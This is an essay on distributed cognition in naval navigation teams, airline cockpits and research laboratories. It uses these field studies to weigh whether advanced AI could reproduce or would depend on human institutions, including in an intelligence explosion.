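# Distributed cognition in teams, ships and institutions, and whether advanced AI can replace it

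## Distributed cognition and the question it raises about advanced AI

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, computing and deciding as processes spread over people, tools and time. Its standard example is a large naval ship entering harbour. Someone has to know at every moment where the ship is and where it is heading. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed aboard several ships that this work can exceed what one person can do close to land, so a team does it. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short summary of the best-known case, describes a team of up to ten people in four connected areas of the bridge. Some take sightings of landmarks and others record and plot them, producing a position on the chart that no crew member worked out alone.

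The approach comes from Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam plant. He spent the last hours of the trip on the bridge as the ship came down Puget Sound to Seattle, and the navigation team caught his attention. He began the research in earnest in 1984. He set out to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first study period at sea how much of the thinking was done by the group. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) gives the full account.

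If Hutchins is right about ships, and laboratories and bureaucracies work in a similar way, an AI system more intelligent than any person might still need human institutions to get much done, or it might reproduce their work inside itself.

### The basic terms

The encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* (Hutchins, 2001) gives two principles that set the approach apart from the rest of cognitive science. First, investigators should draw the boundary of the system they study where little information crosses, so that it contains everything they need to explain the result. Second, handling an instrument or calling out a number can count as a cognitive event, as can anything that happens in a person's head. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) adds that the approach is a perspective on all of cognition rather than a special kind of cognition. It therefore applies to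 a clerk adding figures on paper as much as to a crew.

A cognitive system is the set of people and things that together carry out a piece of cognitive work. An artifact is anything people have made that stores or transforms information, such as a chart, a logbook or a code base. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Hutchins (1999) discusses examples as simple as a string tied round a finger as a reminder and as complex as a computer. He admits that there is no agreement on where the category ends, since rules of thumb do much the same job as objects.

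Navigators can find a ship's speed in knots by dividing the number of yards it covers in three minutes by 100, so 1,500 yards in three minutes means 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards. The rule doesn't help with 4,000 yards in seven minutes, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a printed sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. A straight edge laid across the two known values meets the third scale at the answer, about 17 knots. The navigator only has to line up the edge and read the scale, so being better at algebra wouldn't help. *Cognition, Distributed* concludes that the skill a person needs to use an artifact differs from the computation that the person and artifact achieve together.

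A role is a position with set duties that different people, or machines, can fill. Novices in a navigation team start by taking sightings, which is simple, and move on to plotting as they gain experience, while new people take over their old jobs. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps that coordinates roles and artifacts, such as the cycle of sighting, reporting, recording and plotting that the team repeats until the ship reaches port.

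### Why the intelligence explosion depends on where problem-solving happens

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", which could then do the same. Definitions differ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and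 Anthropic, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. They identify four constraints on this loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. They judge that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

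Good's argument concerns an individual machine, which designs better machines as it becomes more intelligent. The argument is weaker if a laboratory designs the machines. A laboratory's output depends on its members' ability, but also on how they divide the work, what records they inherit and who catches their mistakes, so a large rise in ability alone may not bring a proportionate gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a change to one component of a research system need not improve the system's general ability to do research. It also points out that self-improvement does not require one AI to rewrite its own code. The process can involve people, automated evaluators, computing infrastructure and AI agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks of many steps. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera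 y Arcas (2026) go further and expect any explosion to be social from the start. Distributed cognition therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it suggests that the organisation of research would have to improve as well as the ability of individual machines.

The usual growth model gives organisation a small but exact place. Ord sets out an equation that several recent treatments take from the economist Charles Jones:

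$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it rises, $L$ the number of researchers and $\delta$ the productivity of each. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for losses from duplicated work and poor coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if $\lambda = 1$, but increases it by only about 41% if $\lambda = 0.5$.

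Now suppose that AI does all the research. If $A$ is the efficiency of the software and $C$ is the available computing power, the workforce is $L = CA$. Substituting this gives $A$ an exponent of $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so with $C$ fixed, growth is faster than exponential when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The explosion therefore happens only if the gain from extra workers, after coordination losses, exceeds the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this balance in three subfields of AI, where anything above 1 means acceleration. They warn that the estimates rest on limited data and stylised assumptions.

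The model treats $\lambda$ as a constant. On the distributed view, $\lambda$ is a property of a particular organisation, and there is little reason to assume it would be the same for a million AI workers as for a few thousand human ones. Ord also observes that such a model describes growth in the quantity of labour, which is not the same as growth in intelligence. He adds that capability cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, shrinks toward zero. On that reasoning, any step that an institution performs at human speed, such as an outside review, would set a minimum generation time for as long as the loop had to include that step.

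### Three claims that people run together

The descriptive claim is that systems of people, artifacts and procedures do much of human problem-solving. The dependence claim is that advanced AI can act effectively only as part of human institutions. The replication claim is that an AI system can reproduce inside itself the roles, artifacts and procedures that make institutions competent. The descriptive claim implies neither of the other two, though it is easy to assume that it does.

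Whether navigating a ship takes a team depends on the limits of the team's members, so a machine might manage alone even where no human navigator can. *Learning to navigate* (Hutchins, 1993) reports that away from land, one person working alone does most of the navigation, on passages that can last weeks or months. The team forms in restricted water, where the task may demand more than one person can do. A human cannot sight landmarks from both sides of the ship while plotting the previous set of bearings, but a computer with a camera on each side might be able to.

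The description also does not show that only one organisation can do the work. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that a single statement of the computational problem fits every known technical form of human navigation, even though Western and Micronesian navigators represent and solve it very differently. Several cognitive systems can do the same work, so a study of one cannot prove another impossible. A weaker claim than the dependence claim still holds, which is that the lone navigator relies on charts, instruments and training that other people produced.

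Replicating a distributed cognitive system from a description of it is harder than it looks. *Cognition, Distributed* discusses the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's proposal that a single mind is itself a society of specialised agencies, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's thesis that every high-level mental function appears first between people and only later within one person. A child who now does alone what once took an adult's help has, on a small scale, internalised a distributed process. This is a precedent for taking over a skill, but a bureaucracy involves much more than a skill. Hutchins makes no special commitment about what computations go on inside individual crew members, and he says that computational terms cannot fully describe them, because rank and military identity affect who talks to whom and how. Since his account leaves so much about the parts unspecified, an AI system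 could copy everything in it and still lack whatever made the original work.

The dependence and replication claims would both be false if a machine solved the problem without needing human institutions or imitating them internally. They could also both be partly true. For example, an AI system might reproduce a laboratory's division of work but still need a person to sign for the chemicals.

### What an institution supplies

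Whether an AI system could do without institutions depends on what institutions provide. Four of the things they provide need to be considered separately, because a machine might match people on one and fall short on another.

An institution divides work that is too large for one worker, or that has too many parts to be done at once, and fits the results together. Adding workers does not guarantee that the results will fit. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and concluded, to his surprise, that more communication is not always better. AI may soon make workers cheap. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, the computing power one leading developer already has could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Organizing a workforce of that size is a separate problem.

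Hollan and colleagues describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, such as the nomogram, so that nobody has to start from scratch. They add that inherited methods can also lead people to believe that something possible is impossible. Large language models learn from much of the written part of this knowledge, but it is harder for them to learn what people do by habit or never wrote down.

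The third contribution is checking by people who notice different things. Seifert and Hutchins saw navigation teams make many errors and correct virtually all of them within the team, in part because people in different jobs attend to different aspects of the same information. A second checker with the same blind spots as the first adds little. Copies, meaning several running instances of one trained AI model, may well make the same mistakes on the same questions, so they may add little by checking each other.

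The last element is standing, which means being recognised by others as entitled to do something, such as sign a contract, hold an account or publish a finding. The navigation team has no standing to steer. It supplies positions to the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement, and a more accurate plot would not change who gives the orders. Division of work, stored knowledge and checking could in principle all exist inside a machine, but standing could not, because other people have to grant it. The dependence claim may therefore be strongest for standing, even though standing has little to do with thinking.

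### What each kind of evidence can establish

Field studies record how people actually did a piece of work in more detail than a laboratory can offer, so they bear mainly on the descriptive claim. The observer cannot remove the team to see what happens without it. Hollan and colleagues concede that observation sometimes cannot decide between several explanations, and they propose experiments modelled on the natural setting to do so. Experiments on human teams can identify causes by changing one feature of a group at a time, though they usually involve short tasks and people who have no history together. Conceptual argument can expose a bad inference, as the case of the lone navigator does, but it cannot show how large an effect is. A mathematical model proves that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises have to be checked separately. Ord says that the explosive growth models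 can at best fit a finite stretch of the real process.

Experiments that compare a single model with an organised group of models on the same task test the replication claim most directly. Their results hold for the models and tasks tested, and they soon become outdated. AI companies' own records cover real institutions at work over months, which no experiment does, but the companies decide what to publish, and Chan and colleagues call the coverage and reporting of key indicators "incomplete and uneven". Having AI agents run a business tests all four contributions at once, but it is hard to tell which of them failed and how much people in the background were supplying. Law determines what an AI system may do today in a given jurisdiction, but it doesn't show whether the system would do it well, and legislatures can change it.

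## Field studies of ship crews and cockpits

Field observation is the main support for the descriptive claim about human problem-solving. The best-known fieldwork comes from the bridges of US Navy ships. Hutchins got aboard because he worked for a Navy research centre in San Diego when he began, and he could follow the crew's work because he had navigated racing yachts. He says in *Navigating US Navy Ships* that he went to sea on a series of ships. He recorded the talk on the bridge, and he transcribed every conversation in *Cognition in the Wild* from recordings of actual events. He invented names for the people and the ship, which he calls the Palau.

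### How the crew fixes the ship's position

Near land, the team finds the ship's position by sighting landmarks shown on the chart. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes the steps. Once the team has picked three landmarks, a crew member announces over the intercom when to take the sightings. An operator on each side of the ship looks at a landmark through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a bearing scale. The scale is linked to the gyrocompass, a compass that points to true north. The operator reports the landmark's direction as three digits. The recorder, inside on the bridge, writes the digits in a log and says them aloud. The plotter sets a hoey, a tool like a protractor, to that angle and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line, called a line of position, so it is where the lines for the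 three landmarks cross.

Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the result with radar and other sources. The navigator and an assistant supervise. The crew repeats the whole procedure about every three minutes, an interval that suits the navigators' rule of thumb for finding the ship's speed.

Hutchins calls this work computation, by which he means that a representation passes from one medium to the next. A tower's direction is first the angle of a telescope. It becomes three digits on a scale, then words on the intercom, an entry in the log, the setting of the hoey, and finally a pencil line. The operator lines up a sight and the plotter lines up an instrument. These steps turn three angles into a position without anyone on the bridge doing trigonometry, because the chart already has the landmarks in the right places. The sociologist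 Bruno Latour, writing in the same *Review Symposium*, takes this account of computation to be the book's central idea and stresses that each change of medium makes the next task simpler.

The media also differ in how long they hold information. A spoken bearing is gone in a second. A gauge shows a depth only until the next reading replaces it, as *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* points out, while the chart keeps a permanent record of where the ship has been.

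### Why the plotter draws a third line

Two lines of position are enough to locate a ship, but neither can be used to check the other, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. The procedure therefore calls for three. Seifert and Hutchins explain that the three lines form a small triangle on the chart, and that an error in any one makes the triangle larger.

Suppose one landmark is 2,000 yards due north of the ship and another is 2,000 yards due east. If the operator misreads the northern bearing by 2°, the two lines still cross, about 70 yards from the ship's real position, and nothing on the chart looks odd. If the crew also takes a bearing on a third landmark to the north-east, at the far corner of the square, its line passes through the real position and misses the false one by about 50 yards, so the plotter sees a triangle instead of a point. The plotter can't tell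 from the triangle which bearing is wrong, but it is a good reason to take the bearings again.

The check works best when the errors are independent. If all three bearings in this example are 2° out in the same direction, the lines still meet at a single point, about 100 yards from the ship, because the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle. With most other arrangements a shared error produces a triangle, so navigators can guard against the problem by choosing their landmarks well. But they have to know about the problem, since lines that meet at a point look the same whether the bearings are all correct or all off by the same amount.

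### Who catches the mistakes

Navigation teams make many errors but correct virtually all of them, so the final output doesn't show how many they made. Seifert and Hutchins trace some of these errors to the need to train new members on the job. Experienced members leave, and their replacements can only learn to work with the rest of the team by doing the work.

According to Seifert and Hutchins, to catch an error someone must have access to the mistake or some sign of it, know enough to expect a different result, be paying attention, and have a perspective from which the mistake looks wrong. An operator on the wing of the bridge may treat a bearing as just three digits and pass on an absurd one without noticing. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, which makes the absurdity obvious. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving the operators a display of the full 360° as a reminder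 of what the numbers mean, but they note that an operator who knows roughly what to expect may misread the scale to match.

Bearings pass from the sailors who take them to the sailors who plot them, and sailors move through these jobs in the same order. Whoever receives a bad bearing has therefore usually taken bearings before and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this arrangement.

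They give an example of how such experience helps. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured the distance the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster saw immediately that this couldn't be right. If the ship were 10 miles out and making 10 knots (the figures are invented), it would need an hour to get home. It could spend half of the other three hours sailing west, so it should turn back 25 miles from the harbour. The novice's mark would be at 40 miles, and the return from there would take four hours by itself.

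Attention is the condition most likely to fail under pressure. A busy crew makes more mistakes and has less time to watch for them, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a team normally makes one error per position fix and catches 95% of its errors. If a busy period doubles the errors and cuts the share caught to 80%, eight times as many go uncaught.

Some ships deal with this by appointing an evaluator, a qualified navigator who monitors the work and does none of the calculating. The evaluator has attention to spare for checking whether the plotted position fits the world outside. But the team has one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may notice an error later than someone doing the calculation would. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

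They don't publish error counts either, and "virtually all" has to mean virtually all the errors that somebody noticed. The total would leave out any mistake that both the crew and the observers missed. The recordings and Hutchins's long experience as a navigator make this less of a worry, but the true correction rate could still be lower than it looks.

Copies of a trained AI model wouldn't have to learn the job one after another, so they would avoid the errors that novices make. But unless they had different roles or information, they would lack the plotter's advantage over the operator.

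### What happened when the gyrocompass failed

The most revealing episode in the fieldwork was an accident. *Cognition in the Wild* opens with the Palau losing steam power in a narrow channel at the entrance to San Diego harbour. Hutchins describes how the ship, without propulsion or electricity, lost its steering and narrowly missed a buoy while the crew struggled to steer with the manual backup. The breakdown also took out the gyrocompass. The operators could still sight landmarks, but the alidades now gave only relative bearings, which are angles measured from the ship's bow. To plot anything, the team had to convert each one to a true bearing:

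$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

The compass heading is what the ship's magnetic compass reads. Deviation is the error that the ship's own metal causes in that compass, and it changes with the heading. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. The navigator adds easterly corrections, subtracts westerly ones, and takes off 360° if the total goes past a full circle. For a landmark 45° to the right of the bow, with a compass heading of 090°, a deviation of 2° east and a variation of 14° east, the sum is

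$$045^\circ + 090^\circ + 2^\circ + 14^\circ = 151^\circ$$

The arithmetic is easy, but there is a lot of it, and it can be organised in several ways. Each bearing requires adding up four numbers, which takes three additions, so a fix with three bearings takes nine. If someone first works out the ship's true heading (106° here) with two additions, each bearing needs only one more, and the whole fix takes five. One person can then look after the heading while another deals with the bearings. But anyone who forgets the 2° of deviation when working out the heading puts the same error into all three lines, and comparing the lines is least likely to reveal an error they share.

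*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the crew had to find an arrangement while the ship was still in the harbour, and searched rather chaotically before settling into a stable way of working. In hindsight, it was the kind of solution a designer would hope to produce. Crew members had thought out some of it, but nobody had planned how to divide the mental work. Each person did what seemed to need doing nearby, which changed what was left for the others. Hutchins concludes that the solution existed in the organisation of the work before any of the participants understood it.

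The breakdown is the closest the fieldwork comes to an experiment, because it removed an important artifact from a working team. The team carried on, which supports the account in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins. According to the summary, navigation teams can keep working when a component fails because their members know much of each other's work. An AI system that copied only the team's official procedures would have had procedures that no longer worked after the breakdown.

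But this was one incident, with no second ship for comparison. One person who thought the arithmetic through for a minute might have found the same arrangement sooner, and so might a computer. The incident shows that a group can organise itself without a plan, but not that this is better than having one.

Transcripts may also leave out part of how the crew coped. Hutchins later returned to his video records, and in *Robust Embodied Navigation* he proposes that the team's ability to adapt depended partly on how navigators use their bodies. If so, an AI system that learned the job from what the crew said would miss some of it.

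### How an airliner's crew keeps track of its speeds

From the late 1980s Hutchins turned to commercial aviation, observing more than 100 flights from the cockpit. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) examines what looks like a simple feat of memory, keeping track of the speeds needed for landing. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so as the plane slows to land, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps that let it fly safely at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum speed, which changes with the plane's weight. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them, while extending them too late risks a stall, in which the wing stops holding the plane up. The pilots therefore need to have the right speeds at hand.

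On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilots start preparing their approach speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do. The pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight off a panel and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15°. The landing speed with the flaps at 40° is 128. The same pilot puts the card where both can see it, reads the speeds aloud and slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. The other pilot repeats the numbers and sets the bugs on a second dial. Later, as the needle nears each bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap or slat setting, and the other checks the speed and moves the lever.

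Speed bugs let a pilot see whether a needle has reached a marker instead of having to recall a number. Hutchins thinks other writers were wrong to call them a memory aid, because they do nothing to improve the pilot's memory. In his view, the cockpit as a whole does the remembering.

Another marker, in orange, shows the target speed for the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying has to speak up if the plane is more than five knots off that speed. The marker's base happens to be about ten knots wide, so the pilot only has to check whether the needle points at any part of it. Like the crew of the Palau, the pilots had found a solution that nobody designed. The engineers had chosen that width so the marker would be easy to find without hiding more than one large tick on the dial.

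By the time the plane descends, the speeds are on the card and both dials, and perhaps in both pilots' memories. All of these depend on a single weight, so if the pilot picks the wrong card, the speeds will match but all be wrong. The card normally sits a few inches below the weight display, where the mismatch is easy to spot if anyone looks, but crews don't always catch it. Henriqson, van Winsen and colleagues (2011), in *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, studied the related task of working out take-off speeds after several incidents had shown how vulnerable it was to miscalculation.

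The evidence for cockpits is thinner than it is for ships. Hutchins calls his account "somewhat stylized", and he took the procedures from an airline's operations manual. He left out extended examples from real flights because he thought the technical detail would overwhelm readers. He never saw a crew fail to set the approach speeds, so he had no such failures to study. He also admits that he can't tell how well the pilots themselves remember the speeds. Asking them in a simulator, with the speed card and airspeed dials hidden, would have largely settled this.

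### What these studies leave open

Crew members often helped with each other's tasks, and according to AcaWiki's summary, the real division of labour on the bridge looked very little like the official one. De Vries (2017) argues more generally for studying work in its natural setting because doing so captures variation that rules and procedures miss.

Hutchins didn't remove the recorder from the team to see whether position fixes got worse, or run the same harbour approach with five people instead of ten. He can explain what each role contributes, but not how much, or whether the team could do without it. We therefore can't tell from his transcripts how many of those people a machine could replace.

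A contributor to a mariners' forum, in a thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, says Hutchins's description matches what he saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. He adds that a separate team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup. This adds substantially to Hutchins's account, because it means some of the ship's error checking happened outside the group he treats as the cognitive system.

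Latour would draw the boundary of the system even wider. He points out that the landmarks on shore are there partly because of the chart, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers is responsible for both. The crew can match the harbour to the chart so easily because people on land did much of the work in advance. This makes it hard to say exactly which system is navigating the ship. It also fits the modest version of the dependence claim, in which even a lone navigator relies on what others have made.

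Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires the description of the crew but argues that it would be just as strong without all the talk of cognition and computation. I think he is right that the observations don't prove that a crew literally thinks. But the vocabulary is of some use in *Cognition in the Wild*, because following a bearing from medium to medium shows where an error can enter and who could notice it. This dispute matters little to the question of whether AI can replace a crew. If the crew's success comes from its roles, artifacts and procedures, a machine would have to match what they achieve, whether or not we call that cognition.

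Navigation is also unusually well-defined work. Its methods developed over centuries, the Navy regulates them, and everyone can tell what a good result is. Keller and Bazerman note that crew members, unlike the people in most studies of collaboration, must fit narrow roles fixed in advance. Latour thinks that what is true of quartermasters applying routine knowledge is also true of scientists producing new knowledge, though he expects sceptics to disagree. The evidence for his view has to come from laboratories.

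### Navigation since satellite positioning

Machines now do much of the work that Hutchins recorded. A satellite receiver continuously calculates the ship's position and an electronic chart displays it, so nobody has to sight a landmark, log a bearing or draw a line. This is also considerably faster. A Navy team used to take 40 to 60 seconds to get a fix and report it, while a ship making 10 knots covered roughly 220 to 330 yards.

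The team was one way of finding a ship's position. Satellite receivers took over most of that work without imitating the team, and they contain no recorder or plotter. This suggests that a system doesn't have to reproduce an institution's roles to match its results, at least where the task is as well defined as finding a position. Satellite navigation still depends on institutions, because governments run the satellites and hydrographic offices survey the seabed and update the charts.

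The crew still keeps a lookout, avoids other ships and decides where to go. It also has to check the electronic position against radar, depth and whatever is visible from the bridge, which is easy to neglect when the display is nearly always right. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket. Its satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and switched to estimating the position from heading and speed. The autopilot followed the estimate for more than a day, and the ship ended up about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. A second, independent positioning system was working the whole time, but the officers didn't compare the two.

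*On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* retraces the accident from the crew's point of view to explain why decisions that baffle outsiders made sense at the time. It argues that other researchers were premature in suggesting that the best way to make ships safer might be to reduce or eliminate the human factor, because people are only beginning to understand how automation changes the work that remains.

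## Field studies of laboratories and bureaucracies

Unlike navigators, researchers often have to work out what would count as a result while they look for it, and officials have to decide matters that none of them fully understands. If distributed cognition explained only established routines, it would have little bearing on whether AI could take over research or administration. Several observers have studied this less orderly work since the 1970s.

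### How a laboratory turns samples into facts

In October 1975 Bruno Latour began two years of observation at the Salk Institute in California, in a laboratory that studied hormones made in the brain. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which he wrote with the sociologist Steve Woolgar, focuses on the writing done there. It defines an inscription device as any apparatus that turns a physical substance into a figure or diagram that people in the offices can use. A technician prepares an assay, a counter runs overnight, a computer prints the counts, and someone plots them as a curve. From then on the scientists discuss the curve and rarely mention the steps behind it. A ship's bearing goes through similar changes between the telescope and the chart, although the laboratory does not yet have an equivalent of the chart.

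Latour and Woolgar also sort statements by how factual they have become. The scale runs from guesses, to claims with a hedge or somebody's name attached, to the unqualified statements of a textbook, and finally to things so familiar that nobody states them. A claim moves up as other scientists drop the hedges and the names. The book's main case is TRF, a hormone the brain uses to make the pituitary gland release another hormone. Two rival groups worked for years to identify it, and by the end of 1969 they had established that it was a chain of three amino acids. Other researchers could then use TRF in their own experiments without knowing there had been a dispute.

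A few seconds of conversation can also turn an established fact back into something to test. In the observer's notes, a scientist called John asks his colleague Spencer whether anyone has found a certain substance in tumour cells. Spencer remembers a conference abstract that presented it as well known. John asks what the evidence was, and Spencer isn't sure that the group tested for biological activity directly. John suggests trying it in Monday's bioassay.

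Jonas Salk, who founded the institute, wrote the book's introduction. He had reservations about its larger thesis, that scientific work is thoroughly social, and found many details in his own work that didn't fit it. That thesis matters less here than the observation that a finished fact shows little of how people arrived at it.

Laboratories also differ widely. Knorr Cetina argues that studying laboratories, instead of experiments alone, draws attention to the equipment and symbolic practices around the research. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she compares particle physics at CERN, near Geneva, with molecular biology. A CERN experiment could involve up to 2,000 people and last for decades. No participant understood the whole detector, and the papers listed everyone as an author. The physicists spent much of their time studying the detector's errors and reporting to each other on its condition.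 The molecular biologists mostly worked on their own projects at their own benches. When a procedure failed, they tended to vary it until something worked, relying on the manual and visual skills they had built up through practice. They also cared about the order of authors' names on papers.

Knorr Cetina treats the physics collaboration itself as the producer of knowledge. The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that the work is distributed, but not that the collaboration is a collective knower. Knorr Cetina's comparison of physics with biology makes it risky to generalise about laboratories. An AI system that could do a biologist's project from start to finish might replace one biologist, but the physics experiment has no such individual project to take over.

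Nancy Nersessian, who studies the history and psychology of science, followed biomedical engineering laboratories with several colleagues. *Research Laboratories as Evolving Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2003) argues that these laboratories change their problems and instruments as they work, whereas those of the crew on Hutchins's ship stay much the same from one voyage to the next. Researchers in a tissue-engineering laboratory couldn't experiment on living human arteries, so they built a "flow loop", which pumps liquid over cultured cells to imitate the force of blood on a vessel wall. Newcomers inherited the device and redesigned it, which required them to find out why their predecessors had built it that way.

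Another of the laboratories grew networks of living neurons in a dish. The neurons kept firing in bursts, which the researchers thought were noise that stopped the network from learning. One researcher, largely on his own initiative, built a computer simulation of the dish, and patterns in the simulated bursts led the group to treat the real ones as a possible signal. Nersessian sees this as the work of a system that includes the dish, the simulation and the people. But the case also fits a simpler description, that a capable individual made a good tool and colleagues helped him interpret the results.

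### Where new explanations came from in laboratory meetings

To measure what groups contribute, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in the early 1990s in four leading biology laboratories at an American university, following 19 research projects. In *How scientists think*, he explains that he chose the weekly meetings as his main source because notebooks, papers and interviews left out too much of the reasoning. He interviewed the presenting scientist before and after each meeting to see what had changed.

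In one meeting of a laboratory working on HIV, a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues narrowed three of them, broadened one, replaced two and threw one out. In that laboratory, 30% of inductions and deductions combined premises from more than one person, and 12% involved more than two people.

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker coded four meetings of an immunology laboratory and found that unexpected results took up much of the discussion. The meetings covered 70 experimental conditions. The scientists had expected 22 of the results, had not expected 18, and had made no prediction about the other 30. The expected results prompted 23 exchanges between the presenter and the audience, about one each, and the unexpected results prompted 176, about ten each. When the scientists reasoned about unexpected results, they mostly built theories and made little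 effort to explain the results away. Presenters and their colleagues proposed roughly equal numbers of the new hypotheses.

*Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, a later review by Dunbar and David Klahr, puts the share of unexpected findings at over 50%. In the four meetings, the share was lower. Of the 70 results, 18 were unexpected, which is about 26%, or 45% if results that nobody had made a prediction about are excluded. Dunbar and Baker had also chosen this laboratory because it offered plenty of surprises to study. These data are therefore too selective to estimate how often an AI system doing research would need to revise its plans.

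Dunbar was recording the same laboratory when it made a discovery. A researcher had expected one type of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but he found both types in both places. The director asked what the cells had in common. After several rounds of argument, the group concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and a separate one starts the disease. Everyone had previously assumed that a single mechanism did both. A week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the group's analogies or that the group had reasoned together.

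Without the tape, some of the people who contributed to the discovery would have gone uncredited. *Sources of scientific creativity*, based on observation of a public research institute in Korea, reports a similar pattern, with shared reasoning in 40 of 67 group interactions about unexpected findings. Neither study shows what the researchers would have concluded alone, and someone with another week to think may correct the same mistakes that colleagues catch in an hour. Dunbar knew that laboratory experiments often find groups no better than individuals at producing ideas, and he suspected that this was because the experiments give arbitrary problems to groups of strangers.

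### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people haven't put into words, and perhaps can't. The best-known field study of it concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, current tends to pass through the gas as a spark, but the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the tube, and announced the result in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

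In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff from a place that already had the skill. Collins adds in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded by learning from a go-between who had never built one, and that some people failed even with good contacts.

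The missing details could be very small. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes people who followed the published circuit diagram and built something that looked like a laser but wouldn't lase. The diagram shows a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so a builder naturally puts it on the bench, which requires a long connecting lead. A long lead has too much inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current and the pulse arrives too slowly. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it, whether or not they knew what it was for.

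Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by cooperating.

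Only some of the causes of these gaps had to do with knowledge that is hard to express. Scientists were also competing with each other, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article proves you have done something without enabling others to do it. Another scientist said he told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

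Collins argues that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. The laser case is weak evidence for this, because anyone can now write "keep the lead short" in the instructions. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. The Russians hung the crystal from a greased thread. According to a Nature editorial, the Western groups struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This technique can also be written into instructions now that someone has noticed it.

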